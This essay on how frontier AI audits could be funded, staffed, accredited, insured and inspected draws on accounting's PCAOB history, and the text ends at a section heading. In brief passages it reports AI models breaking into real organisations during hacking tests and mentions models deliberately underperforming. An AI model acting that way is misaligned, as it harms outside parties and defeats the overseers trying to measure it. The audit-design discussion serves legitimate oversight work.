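The EU's medical device regulation, which has applied since 2021, changed the inspections, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of the products. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not serve the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

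An AI auditing standard should require the auditor to test the model that customers are using, on a date the developer doesn't know, and to choose which internal records to read. If the client objects, the auditor can then explain that the standard requires these steps.

### Other ways to pay

| Model | Who chooses the auditor | Main weakness | For frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | A developer can stop contributing | Proposed in 2025, not set up |
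| Compulsory levy | Whoever the law names | Needs a legislature, and developers will lobby over the rate | None |
| Assignment by a third party, at a fixed fee | A regulator or nonprofit | Few auditors have the right skills, and the developer must agree or be under a legal duty | None |
| Payment by insurers | The insurer | Insurers have little reason to care about losses above the policy limit | An insurer has standards for AI products, but no regular audits of frontier developers exist |
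| Payment by buyers | A group of customers | Each buyer would rather let the others pay | None |
| Philanthropy | Usually the evaluator and developer together | Gifts are unpredictable and some donors own shares in developers | Supports METR and AVERI |
| Government testing | The government | Budgets and priorities change with politics | Institutes in the UK, the US and elsewhere |

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a pooled AI Assessment Fund in the July 2025 Tech Policy Press article that called philanthropy insufficient. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion at the top companies. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. An independent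 nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society.

The sums are large enough to fund assessments. At AVERI's lower rate, $10 million pays for about 21 staff-years, and METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took about half a staff-year. Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis for the contributions than capital spending, because under the latter a developer that rents its computing power would pay far less than one that builds its own data centres.

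A bigger problem is that contributions would be voluntary. If one company provided a third of the money, the fund's managers would worry about upsetting it, much as an auditor worries about upsetting a client. Koivula and Tlaie also want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to bring the founders together and provide the initial funding. The fund could reduce the pressure to please contributors by collecting three years of contributions in advance and refusing refunds. A compulsory levy would remove that pressure because developers could not withdraw. But a levy would not settle who chooses the auditor, and developers who could choose their own could still shop for a lenient one.

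Insurers want accurate audits because they pay for accidents, but they pay only up to the policy limit. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $50 billion, so it gains nothing from an audit that makes the worst accidents less severe. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance would need clear liability laws, and that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because they could be global.

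Buyers want accurate results too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the company-paid agency probably had the most business at stake. But if one hospital pays for an audit, the others benefit too, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A trade association could fund an audit by collecting $1,000 from each of a thousand hospitals, but it would still need the developer to give its auditor access.

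Governments can pay for testing without asking developers for money. The UK AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year and has over 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. Government testers can also use secret intelligence about attackers. But they tend to concentrate on national security and publish little. A government that wants its country's developers to outcompete foreign ones may also not welcome bad test results about them.

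In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues declined to recommend any one model for appointing and paying auditors, because there was so little evidence. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of the year, but little has been made.

### A lottery without a law

A nonprofit that does no audits itself could run a small version of the Gujarat scheme with two or three willing developers. Each developer would deposit a fixed fee with the nonprofit before anyone chose the auditor. The fee should cover the full cost of the audit, estimated from the hours both sides logged in the pilots, and the cost of a second team to repeat about a fifth of the work.

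The nonprofit would list the auditors who have the skills for the claim and no serious conflict of interest, then draw one at random for a two-year term. The developer may have a legitimate worry about an auditor's security, so it could reject one name, with a published reason. After that it could not dismiss the auditor. If it left the scheme early, it would lose the deposit and the nonprofit would announce its departure.

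The scheme would still depend on developers agreeing to join, and those with the most to hide probably wouldn't. The scheme would at least stop a developer that had joined from punishing a particular auditor. The nonprofit should charge a flat fee for running it, since taking a percentage of each audit's price would give the nonprofit a reason to keep developers happy.

The first sign of failure would probably be a low price. In Gujarat, the average fee was well below the cost of the measurements, a sign that auditors were skipping them. If auditors offer to work for less than the logged hours would cost, the nonprofit should find out what they plan to leave out. It should also worry if developers repeatedly reject the same auditor, or if the list for an important claim has only one auditor.

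### How much revenue from one client

Where developers pay their auditors directly, a limit on revenue from any one client can reduce the pressure. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically use 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a warning level.

If an auditor has *n* clients that pay equal fees, each provides 1/*n* of its revenue. To keep each client's share below 15%, the auditor needs at least seven clients, each providing 14.3%. To keep each share below 10%, it needs at least eleven, because with ten clients each provides exactly 10%. The auditor needs more clients if fees are unequal. For example, if one client pays twice as much as each of the others, the auditor needs at least 13 clients to keep that client's share below 15%.

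There are too few frontier developers for this. An auditor that worked for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI at equal fees would get 16.7% of its revenue from each, and so would fail even the looser test. Three competing auditors with seven clients each would need 21 developers, unless developers paid for several audits a year.

Other income can make up the difference, but an auditor needs a lot of it. If three frontier clients pay $1 million each, the auditor needs more than $6.67 million in total revenue to keep each client below 15% of it, so more than half has to come from other sources. With a 10% limit, more than 70% does.

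Auditing hiring software or hospital chatbots makes the auditor less dependent on frontier developers, but its staff would spend most of their time on different problems. Grants and government contracts make the auditor dependent on whoever provides them, so the limit should cover donors as well as clients. Consulting for the developers it audits doesn't help, because that raises their share of the auditor's income.

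A large consulting firm could easily meet the limit, since even a $50 million contract may be a tiny part of its revenue. But the career of the partner who runs its AI audits may depend on that contract. The limit should therefore apply to the audit team as well as the firm.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold. A standard could begin at 25%, which an auditor can stay below with five equal clients, and fall to 15% on a fixed date. Meanwhile, auditors should publish each client's share of their revenue. An auditor working through a pooled fund might get all its revenue from that fund. This is acceptable only if the fund has no interest in the findings and no contributor can tell the fund whom to hire.

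### Shares, jobs and familiar faces

Changing who pays the audit firm doesn't remove an auditor's personal financial interests. If an auditor owns $2 million of a developer's shares and a bad report cuts their value by 10%, the auditor loses $200,000. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and other team members to disclose any stake they hold. The ban should also cover shares in rival developers, because an auditor who owns them might profit from a harsh report.

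A standard can reasonably ignore the small stakes in developers that many people own through index funds. A former employee of a private company may own a large stake that they cannot sell at short notice, and they should stay off audits of that company until they can sell it.

Future jobs can influence an auditor as much as past ones, so a cooling-off period should apply both to developers' staff who become auditors and to auditors who want to join a developer. US law already bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top finance executives worked for the firm on the company's audit in the past year. The rule for AI auditors should apply as soon as job talks begin, because someone negotiating a salary with a developer is already poorly placed to judge it impartially.

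Consulting for a developer creates two conflicts of interest for its auditor. An auditor who helped design the developer's monitoring system would later have to judge its own advice. The developer could also punish a critical audit by cancelling the consulting, without having to explain a change of auditor. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company. The simplest rule is that an auditor should sell nothing else, including software tools, to a developer it audits.

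Rotation keeps auditors from becoming too familiar with the company they audit, but it also loses what they have learned about it. Listed companies in the UK must put their audit out to tender at least every ten years and change firms after twenty, while in the US only the lead partner has to change, after five. Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms did not prevent widespread false reporting, so rotation is no substitute for checking auditors' work. While there are so few AI auditors, it makes sense to replace the lead auditor every three years and let the firm stay longer.

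Rules like these could exclude most of the people who understand frontier models. There are probably a few hundred such specialists, and many have worked for a developer or own shares in one. If half of 300 specialists held such shares and half of the rest had left a developer too recently, only 75 could work on audits. Brundage and colleagues accept that a complete ban could leave too few auditors. They suggest that a recent employee could join an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor without the same conflict.

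That is a sensible compromise, but the lead auditor could end up leading in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues think requiring lead auditors to sign their findings may help. The standard should also keep people with conflicts of interest away from judgments such as whether a risk is acceptable, and give them tasks that somebody else can repeat, such as trying to break a safeguard. The audit report should list every exception and the reason for it. If most reports contain an exception for the lead auditor, the rule has stopped working, and the nonprofit should either narrow the audits to what people without conflicts can do or call them something else.

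## Training, certifying and accrediting auditors

Rules on conflicts of interest bar some people from leading an audit, but they don't show whether the others are competent. Buyers mostly can't judge this themselves. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that would-be auditors can look impressive on LinkedIn without ever having done the work. A Fortune 100 company that wants an evaluation calls one of a few well-known evaluators. Capable newcomers therefore have no way to prove their skill, and buyers get no warning if a well-known evaluator becomes careless.

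### What a profession has

People can rely on an accountant they have never met because the profession has already done some checking for them.

| | US accountants | AI auditors, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Body of knowledge | Published accounting and auditing standards | Methods that change within months; few agreed criteria for a model's behaviour |
| Entry test | A national exam, plus education and supervised experience | Several private certificates, but no common exam |
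| Code of conduct | Rules on independence and confidentiality, which state boards enforce | AEF-1 covers some of this for evaluators that adopt it |
| Continuing training | About 40 hours a year in most states | Only as a condition of keeping some private certificates |
| Expulsion | A state board can revoke the licence | An issuer can withdraw its certificate, but the holder can usually go on auditing |

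Expulsion makes the other four enforceable, since a code of conduct has little effect on auditors who can break it and keep working. Training can still help before anybody has the power to expel auditors. In aviation, Davis and colleagues note, outside auditors must complete set training in AS9100, the industry's quality standard.

The knowledge an AI auditor needs is split between two groups. Accountants and certifiers know how to gather evidence, resist pressure from clients and take responsibility for a written opinion, while AI researchers know how models fail. Brown observes that the firms best placed to test AI systems often lack deep training in assurance, and vice versa. An exam that covered only one group's knowledge would pass accountants who cannot tell when a model is underperforming on purpose, or researchers who have never had to refuse a client's preferred wording.

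### The accreditation chain

Under most certification schemes, buyers don't have to judge the certifier themselves, because an accreditation body does. For example, a company that sells diagnostic software might hire BSI to certify it under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. National accreditation bodies in the US, the Netherlands and the UK have accredited BSI for this standard. An accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures and watches its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies also review each other under international agreements, so a buyer in Japan can rely on a certificate from a firm that the British body accredited. More countries are starting to accredit certifiers for this standard, including India, whose accreditation board, NABCB, set its requirements in *Accreditation Criteria for AIMS* (2026).

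ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products. It requires that whoever decides to grant a certificate did not do the testing, and forbids certifiers to sell clients advice on the products they certify. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that build or use AI and requires policies, risk assessments and records. ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It covers their impartiality, their finances, and the competence of their auditors and technical experts, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). It also has rules for calculating how long an audit should take, according to AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*.

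An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a company has a process for managing AI risks and follows it, which doesn't show that the company's models are safe. Brown gives the example of a company with excellent documents that still uses a biased hiring model, which an audit of the management system won't catch. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and the next year it found that its models had broken into four real organisations during hacking tests. The certificate may still have been correct, because a company can have a sound process and still misconfigure a test.

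The certificate can still save an AI auditor some work. If a certifier has already confirmed that a developer keeps reliable approval records, an auditor can start from those records when checking whether the developer followed its release gate. The certificate is almost no use for checking whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon.

### Rival laboratories, one standard

Product certification comes closer to what that auditor needs, because a laboratory tests the product itself. In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs the nationally recognised testing laboratory programme, which ended UL's privileged position. OSHA leaves the writing of test standards to private bodies such as UL. It recognises about twenty laboratories, each for specific standards, and requires them to be independent of the manufacturers whose products they test.

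A company that makes industrial heaters can have UL Solutions or a rival such as Intertek test them against a UL standard. Intertek puts its own ETL mark on products that pass, and OSHA accepts either company's mark.

An AI accreditor could recognise auditors for one standard at a time, as accreditors do with laboratories. It could recognise SecureBio for tests of biological risk without vouching for its work on hacking. If the standard belonged to a separate body, a developer could also keep the same criteria when replacing an auditor that closed or raised its prices.

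However, competition between auditors would be riskier than between laboratories. An electrical standard specifies what voltage to apply and for how long, so a cheap laboratory has little room to be lenient. AI auditors still choose most of their own tests, so they could win developers' business by choosing easy ones.

### The credentials on offer

No comparable chain exists for people who audit frontier models. The main certification programs certify quite different things, and the newest does not qualify people as auditors.

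| Offering | Who can obtain it | What it tests | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Association of Algorithmic Auditors | Nobody as of May 2026; its route for recognising training was still in development | Not settled | Its members, and firms whose courses it recognises |
| ForHumanity Certified Auditor | People who train on ForHumanity's audit criteria | Risk assessment, compliance with the EU's AI Act, setting an audit's scope | ForHumanity, because each new auditor spreads its criteria |
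| Advanced in AI Audit, from ISACA | Holders of certain audit qualifications, such as certified public accountants | AI governance, AI operations, audit techniques | ISACA and its existing members |
| Offering from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Companies with AI systems or agents | The company's controls and the agent's behaviour | Accounting firms and AIUC |

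The algorithmic auditors' association comes closest to the accountants' model, because it is working on a code of conduct as well as training. Brown thinks the association deserves support, but his firm sells its own auditor certificate and would benefit if the association recognised that certificate.

ForHumanity's certificate is tied to its own audit scheme. *ForHumanity Certified Auditor (FHCA)* describes training on every criterion for the AI Act, including how to classify a system and fit the audit to its life cycle. These skills would be little help to someone trying to get dangerous answers from a frontier model.

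ISACA, an association for IT auditors, opens its AI audit exam only to people who already hold one of three audit qualifications, according to Datacentre Solutions' *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*. This requirement ensures that candidates know how to audit, but it probably excludes most of METR's researchers, who have done more frontier AI assessments than nearly anyone eligible for the exam.

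No published evidence shows that holders of any of these credentials audit better than other people. A nonprofit could test this cheaply by checking whether auditors with a credential find more planted faults than auditors without one. If the credential made no difference, the nonprofit could use the exercise as the entry test instead.

### The accountants and the insurer

The AICPA and AIUC, the insurer that helped fund AVERI, announced their offering in October 2026. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), it combines two existing products, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on how a service company protects its customers' data, and AIUC-1 is AIUC's own standard for AI agents. The AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, describes the offering as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

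AIUC-1 certification requires more than a policy check. Sensiba, an accounting firm that does these audits, says the auditor must review the AI agent's code, settings and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it is certified. AIUC also repeats the technical tests every quarter, which suits products that change often.

AIUC does nearly all the jobs that other industries learned to separate. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and, since AIUC-1 does not define "agent", also decides which of its agents to submit.

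AIUC's own team starts by helping the client find gaps in its controls, and the whole assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier could point out a gap but not sell advice on how to close it.

AIUC's founders reply that they will lose money if the agents they certify cause losses. The fire insurers who funded the early UL had the same incentive, and it worked well for them. The incentive works only if AIUC bears a substantial share of the losses. If AIUC passed most of the risk to other insurers, it would earn more from issuing an extra certificate than it would lose from a bad one.

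Clients seem to understand the limits of certificates. KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent that interviews its staff, and a KPMG spokesperson told CFO Dive that the certificate does not eliminate risks. A frontier developer's certificate would cover a particular agent but would not show whether the underlying model could help with a weapon.

### A programme for frontier auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program, which the evaluation field would set up itself. Every accredited auditor would first qualify in the basics of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, alignment, biosecurity, cybersecurity or control (preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it). An organisation could earn accreditation through its qualified staff and its quality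 management system. Governments could require that accreditation when they buy AI services.

Experts without accreditation could still do limited technical work. A virologist might write questions about pathogens and judge a model's answers, and an accredited lead auditor would sign the conclusion. This rule is sensible because few virologists would take an auditing exam for two weeks' work a year.

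Brundage and colleagues also want to give academics supplementary training. Professors, postdocs and graduate students have many of the necessary skills, and some would welcome the income. They are less likely than former employees to own a developer's shares, but many graduate students hope to work for a developer, so cooling-off rules would have to cover them too. Academics also have classes to teach and cannot respond immediately when a developer has an incident, so they are better suited to planned work, such as repeating part of another team's audit.

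If the field accredits itself, METR, Apollo Research and other established evaluators would have a conflict of interest, because they would help decide who may compete with them. Until a public oversight body can revoke accreditation, a nonprofit that performs no audits could run the exam, with auditors in a minority on the board that sets the pass mark.

### How many auditors the field needs

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who objected to Anthropic's redaction power, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko that an audit team should include someone for every role on the developer's team, because it cannot audit a job that none of its members knows how to do. An auditor who has never trained a large model may not know which training records to ask for.

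The table estimates how many auditors this rule would require and compares that number with a much smaller team. It assumes twelve frontier developers worldwide. Four are close enough to the best performance to need an audit at AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels, and the other eight need AAL-1. Under Chiodo's rule, each of the four leading developers gets a lead auditor and twelve specialists in areas such as pretraining, safeguards, security and computing infrastructure. The smaller team is what $1 million per leading developer would pay for at AVERI's lower rate of $464,000 per staff-year. That $1 million is the lowest cost Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-2.

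| | Role-for-role teams | Small teams |
|---|---|---|
| Four leading developers | 52 staff-years (13 people each, all year) | 8.6 staff-years |
| Eight other developers | 10 staff-years (5 people each for three months) | 10 staff-years |
| Second teams that repeat a fifth of the work | 12.4 staff-years | 3.7 staff-years |
| Total audit work per year | 74.4 staff-years | 22.3 staff-years |
| Auditors needed, if each spends two-thirds of the year on audits | 112 | 34 |
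| Auditors available | 38 | 38 |
| Shortfall | 74 | None |

The supply figure starts from the earlier illustration, in which 75 of 300 specialists had no disqualifying shares or recent job at a developer. It assumes that half of those 75 would choose auditing over research or government work. A programme that added 25 auditors a year, after departures, would take about three years to close the larger gap.

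Whether there is a shortage thus depends mainly on how literally one takes Chiodo's rule. Full teams would cost about $6 million a year per leading developer. That is much closer to the estimated price of AAL-3, the level at which an audit should catch most deliberate concealment, than to the lowest price of AAL-2. Chiodo is right that auditors miss what nobody on the team understands, but one person can often cover two related roles, and a team could examine some roles one year and others the next. The need probably lies between the two columns.

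Even the small teams could run short of particular skills. Four role-for-role teams would need six people who have run large training jobs, if each person spends two-thirds of the year on audits. Nearly everyone with that experience got it at a developer, and they are the people most likely to own that developer's shares. AI agents could do some of the routine work, as they did in the OpenAI inquiry, but an auditor who uses a developer's model to examine that developer has to check the model's work carefully.

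### Accrediting early or late

Brown told Fathom that accreditation is the infrastructure he would build first. If the field waits, buyers will probably choose auditors by brand, which favours large consulting firms whether or not they understand frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that Brown cites, has argued that AI assurance should be plural and not "in the hands of a few consultancies".

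ANAB, the US accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba. The dedicated standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in 2025. Until then, accreditors could rely on the general standard for certifying management systems. That was fairly safe because checking whether a company follows its own policies is much the same job in any industry.

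Methods for testing frontier models change much faster. An exam written in December 2025 would have focused on questioning models from outside, because METR did not carry out the first embedded assessment until three months later. Auditors who passed it would have held a valid certificate for a job that was already changing, and might have resisted a new exam that made it less valuable.

An entry rule can also unintentionally shut out newcomers. If candidates needed two years' experience of frontier audits, almost all of them would come from the existing evaluators. AIUC partly addressed this problem by granting provisional accreditation, which Sensiba held before announcing its full accreditation (Sensiba, 2026).

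A nonprofit could accredit people now for the skills that will not change much, such as handling secrets, declaring conflicts, weighing evidence and writing a conclusion. The UK government has started in roughly this way. According to Brown, it convened a group to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework, and committed £11 million to a fund for AI assurance. Endorsements for technical skills should lapse after a year unless the holder passes a new practical test. Anyone should be able to take that test, and people who pass but have no experience could work under an accredited lead until they have finished two audits.

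The nonprofit should publish how many candidates pass and where they work. If nearly everyone passes, or if most of those who pass work for the organisations that supplied the examiners, it should bring in outside examiners. If it has not withdrawn a single certificate after several years and many complaints, it has probably stopped checking the auditors it certified.

### Safe harbours and the liability gap

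A qualified auditor may still refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, because one lawsuit could cost far more than the fee. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million, the auditor reports a serious flaw, and the developer's market value falls by $5 billion. If the developer sues, the auditor could be bankrupt by the time it wins. Researchers who test models without a contract may break the developer's terms of service and lose their accounts.

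A *safe harbour* is a promise that people who meet certain conditions will not face certain penalties. Brundage and colleagues want one that protects testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. A tester would have to work under disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly, and not take or misuse sensitive information, and in a dispute would have to show that it had done so. Developers could promise most of this without a new law, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws.

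A developer can promise not to sue over tests of its own model, but it cannot waive the rights of an outside company that a test agent breaks into. Such break-ins happened repeatedly in 2026, so the conditions should also require the tester to confirm, before the test begins, that the test system is cut off from the internet.

Protecting auditors too well could create a *liability gap*, in which an injured person can recover money from neither the developer nor the auditor. In the PIP implant scandal, the manufacturer went into liquidation in 2010, so many of the women sought compensation from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. A law that shielded certifiers from patients' claims would have left most of these women with almost nobody to sue. With AI, the gap could open even if the developer stayed solvent, because the developer might cite a clean audit in its defence while the auditor relied on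 its safe harbour.

A legislature can avoid this by treating the two kinds of lawsuit differently. It could bar developers from suing over findings that an auditor reached honestly and with reasonable care. Injured people could still sue a negligent auditor for up to perhaps ten times the audit fee, and a clean audit would not reduce the developer's own liability. If a hospital's patients suffered $50 million of harm after a careless $1 million audit, they could recover up to $10 million from the auditor, and the developer would remain liable for whatever the auditor did not pay.

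The limit helps patients only if the auditor can pay, so the law should also require auditors to carry insurance. Brown wants policies designed for AI auditors, because general liability cover may not fit the work. But insurers have little basis for pricing such policies until it is clear who is liable when an audited system causes harm, so the legislature would have to settle liability first.

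## Inspecting the auditors' work

An auditor who has passed an exam and bought insurance can still do careless work. A client that wants a lenient audit has no reason to complain about it, so someone other than the client has to inspect the auditor's files. In the United States, accounting firms reviewed each other for 25 years before Congress gave the job to outsiders.

### From peer review to outside inspection

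In the 1970s, the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad and a series of bribery scandals led senators to consider regulating auditors. The accountants' institute, the AICPA, offered a voluntary system instead. From 1977, each firm that audited listed companies hired another firm to review its quality controls, and a Public Oversight Board watched the process on the public's behalf.

Charles Bowsher, the board's last chairman, told the Senate in 2002 that he thought the early reviews had led to major improvements. But reviewers skipped any audit that was under investigation or in litigation, so they missed the ones most likely to have gone wrong. The profession's disciplinary bodies could not compel testimony, and they postponed cases for years while lawsuits were pending. The audit firms also controlled the board's funding, and in 2000 they refused to pay for a review of whether they were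 obeying the rules on owning shares in their clients.

Peer review still gave clients some useful information. Audit firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after critical ones, and firms with more reported weaknesses were more likely to face malpractice claims.

The system ended after Enron, an energy-trading company that had used partnerships to keep debts off its books, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had charged it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000. When Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained about him and Andersen took him off the account. As investigators looked into Enron, Andersen employees shredded Enron documents. In January 2002, Deloitte nevertheless gave Andersen's quality controls a clean opinion in its peer review.

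The Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* recounts that Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, too late to save the firm.

The Public Oversight Board had already voted to dissolve itself. The head of the SEC, the market regulator, had privately negotiated a replacement scheme with the AICPA and the largest firms, and Bowsher's board thought that continuing to appear to oversee them would mislead the public. In May 2002, the GAO, Congress's watchdog, called self-regulation "broken" in *Accounting Profession* (2002). The next month WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed an even larger fraud, and in July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB.

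### How the PCAOB works

Under the U.S. Code (2019), the PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, not a government agency, and only Congress can dissolve it. The SEC appoints its five full-time members after consulting the Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve. Exactly two must be, or have been, certified public accountants, and none may share in an audit firm's profits. Members can serve at most two five-year terms.

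A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company, and by registering it agrees to hand over documents and testimony. The PCAOB writes the auditing standards, but the SEC must approve them and the PCAOB's annual budget. Most of the money comes from a levy on listed companies and securities brokers. The levy was $306 million of the $362.1 million budget for 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026). Audit firms pay only the cost of processing their registrations and annual reports, so they can't cut off the PCAOB's funding as they did with Bowsher's board.

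The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures* describes the steps. Inspectors choose which audits to examine, and which parts of each, mostly based on risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. They read the working papers, interview the audit team and put any suspected deficiency in writing. The firm can reply before the PCAOB decides what to publish. Inspectors may examine audits that are in litigation, which peer reviewers skipped.

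The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to act, but investors seldom learn about the weaknesses that affect the most audits. That may be why clients seem to have given less attention to PCAOB reports than to the old peer reviews.

Inspections also depend on the audit firm not knowing which files the inspectors will open. From 2015, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff then went back over the working papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. The risk of such leaks would be greater in AI auditing, because frontier auditors want to hire the same few hundred people who could inspect them.

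The PCAOB can fine a firm, restrict its work, revoke its registration or bar individuals. The statute sets the maximum fine for a firm at $2 million per violation, or $15 million for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent conduct. Only this more serious conduct can lead to revocation. A firm can appeal to the SEC, and the penalty does not normally take effect until the SEC has dealt with the appeal.

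### What the deficiency rates measure

The PCAOB's most widely quoted figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
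| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All six | 34% | 26% | 13% |

Smaller firms do worse on average. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

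Inspectors favor audits that are likely to have problems, so none of these figures is a failure rate for audits in general. Suppose a firm audits 1,000 clients, 100 of them risky, and its work is deficient for 30% of the risky clients and 5% of the rest. Its true deficiency rate is 7.5%, but if inspectors pick 50 risky audits and 14 others, they will find problems in about 16 of the 64, or 25%. Inspection figures can also be too low, since inspectors examine only parts of each audit and may miss deficiencies in the rest.

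A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors see the auditor's files but not the company's books, so they often cannot tell. CAQ, the audit firms' association, counted one restatement of accounts among the 312 audits that inspectors examined at these six firms in the 2025 cycle (*Audit Insider*, 2026). In the other deficient audits, the accounts may have been right even though the auditor hadn't done enough to know it. Similarly, an AI evaluator could declare a model safe on too little evidence and still be right.

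George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts that the steep fall in 2025 reflects better auditing alone. He calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that chance would produce a drop like EY's about once in 6,000 times. EY attributes its drop to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed. He notes that the four largest firms' reports were dated up to two months apart, when all four had the same date the year before.

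Kramer admits that this is speculation. Inspectors may also have chosen different kinds of audits, and the PCAOB warns that results may not be comparable from year to year. The law keeps draft findings confidential, so outsiders can't settle the question. A body that inspects AI auditors could avoid the same suspicion by publishing how many proposed findings its board removed and why.

A nonprofit evaluation body would have little use for annual rates of deficient audits. With a dozen frontier developers, it could inspect every audit, but with so few audits, a fall from three deficient ones to one would happen by chance about 30% of the time.

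### Whether inspection improves audits

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced inspection in the US together with other reforms, so the effect of inspection alone is hard to isolate. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, avoided this problem by studying foreign companies listed in the US. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors too, but some governments, including China's at the time, kept its inspectors out. Lamoreaux could therefore compare auditors that faced inspection with those that did not, among companies subject to the same US listing rules.

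Auditors open to inspection warned that a client might not survive, and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, more often than auditors who were not. Their clients also manipulated reported profits less. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began. The effect appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one.

This is good evidence, but governments did not decide at random whether to admit inspectors, and countries that admitted them may have changed in other ways at the same time. Auditors may also have issued more warnings because they became more cautious rather than more accurate. The fall in profit manipulation makes it less likely that caution alone explains the increase.

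Lamoreaux measured the effect of being open to inspection, which comes partly from the threat of being inspected. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that an auditor's first actual inspection improved audit quality further. They studied clients not listed in the US, across 55 countries, so the inspectors had no authority over those audits. The auditors seem to have changed how they worked for all their clients.

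DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that inspections improved audits of companies' financial controls, because firms corrected the deficiencies that inspectors identified. This result was not assured. Inspectors do not choose audits at random, they note, so fixing the problems found in those audits might not improve a firm's other work. Audit firms might also have resisted costly fixes, because clients are more likely to dismiss auditors who charge higher fees or give harsher opinions.

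Inspection also seems to have made investors trust company accounts more. The inspection regime reached different companies at different times, and *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) uses these differences in timing to study its effect. After the regime reached a company, the share price responded more strongly to surprising profit figures, as it should if investors found the figures more credible.

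Researchers could do these studies because companies go bankrupt and correct their accounts often enough to provide data. Serious AI accidents are much rarer, so an inspector of AI auditors would have to create its own evidence, for instance by planting faults and recording whether auditors found more of them after being inspected.

### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

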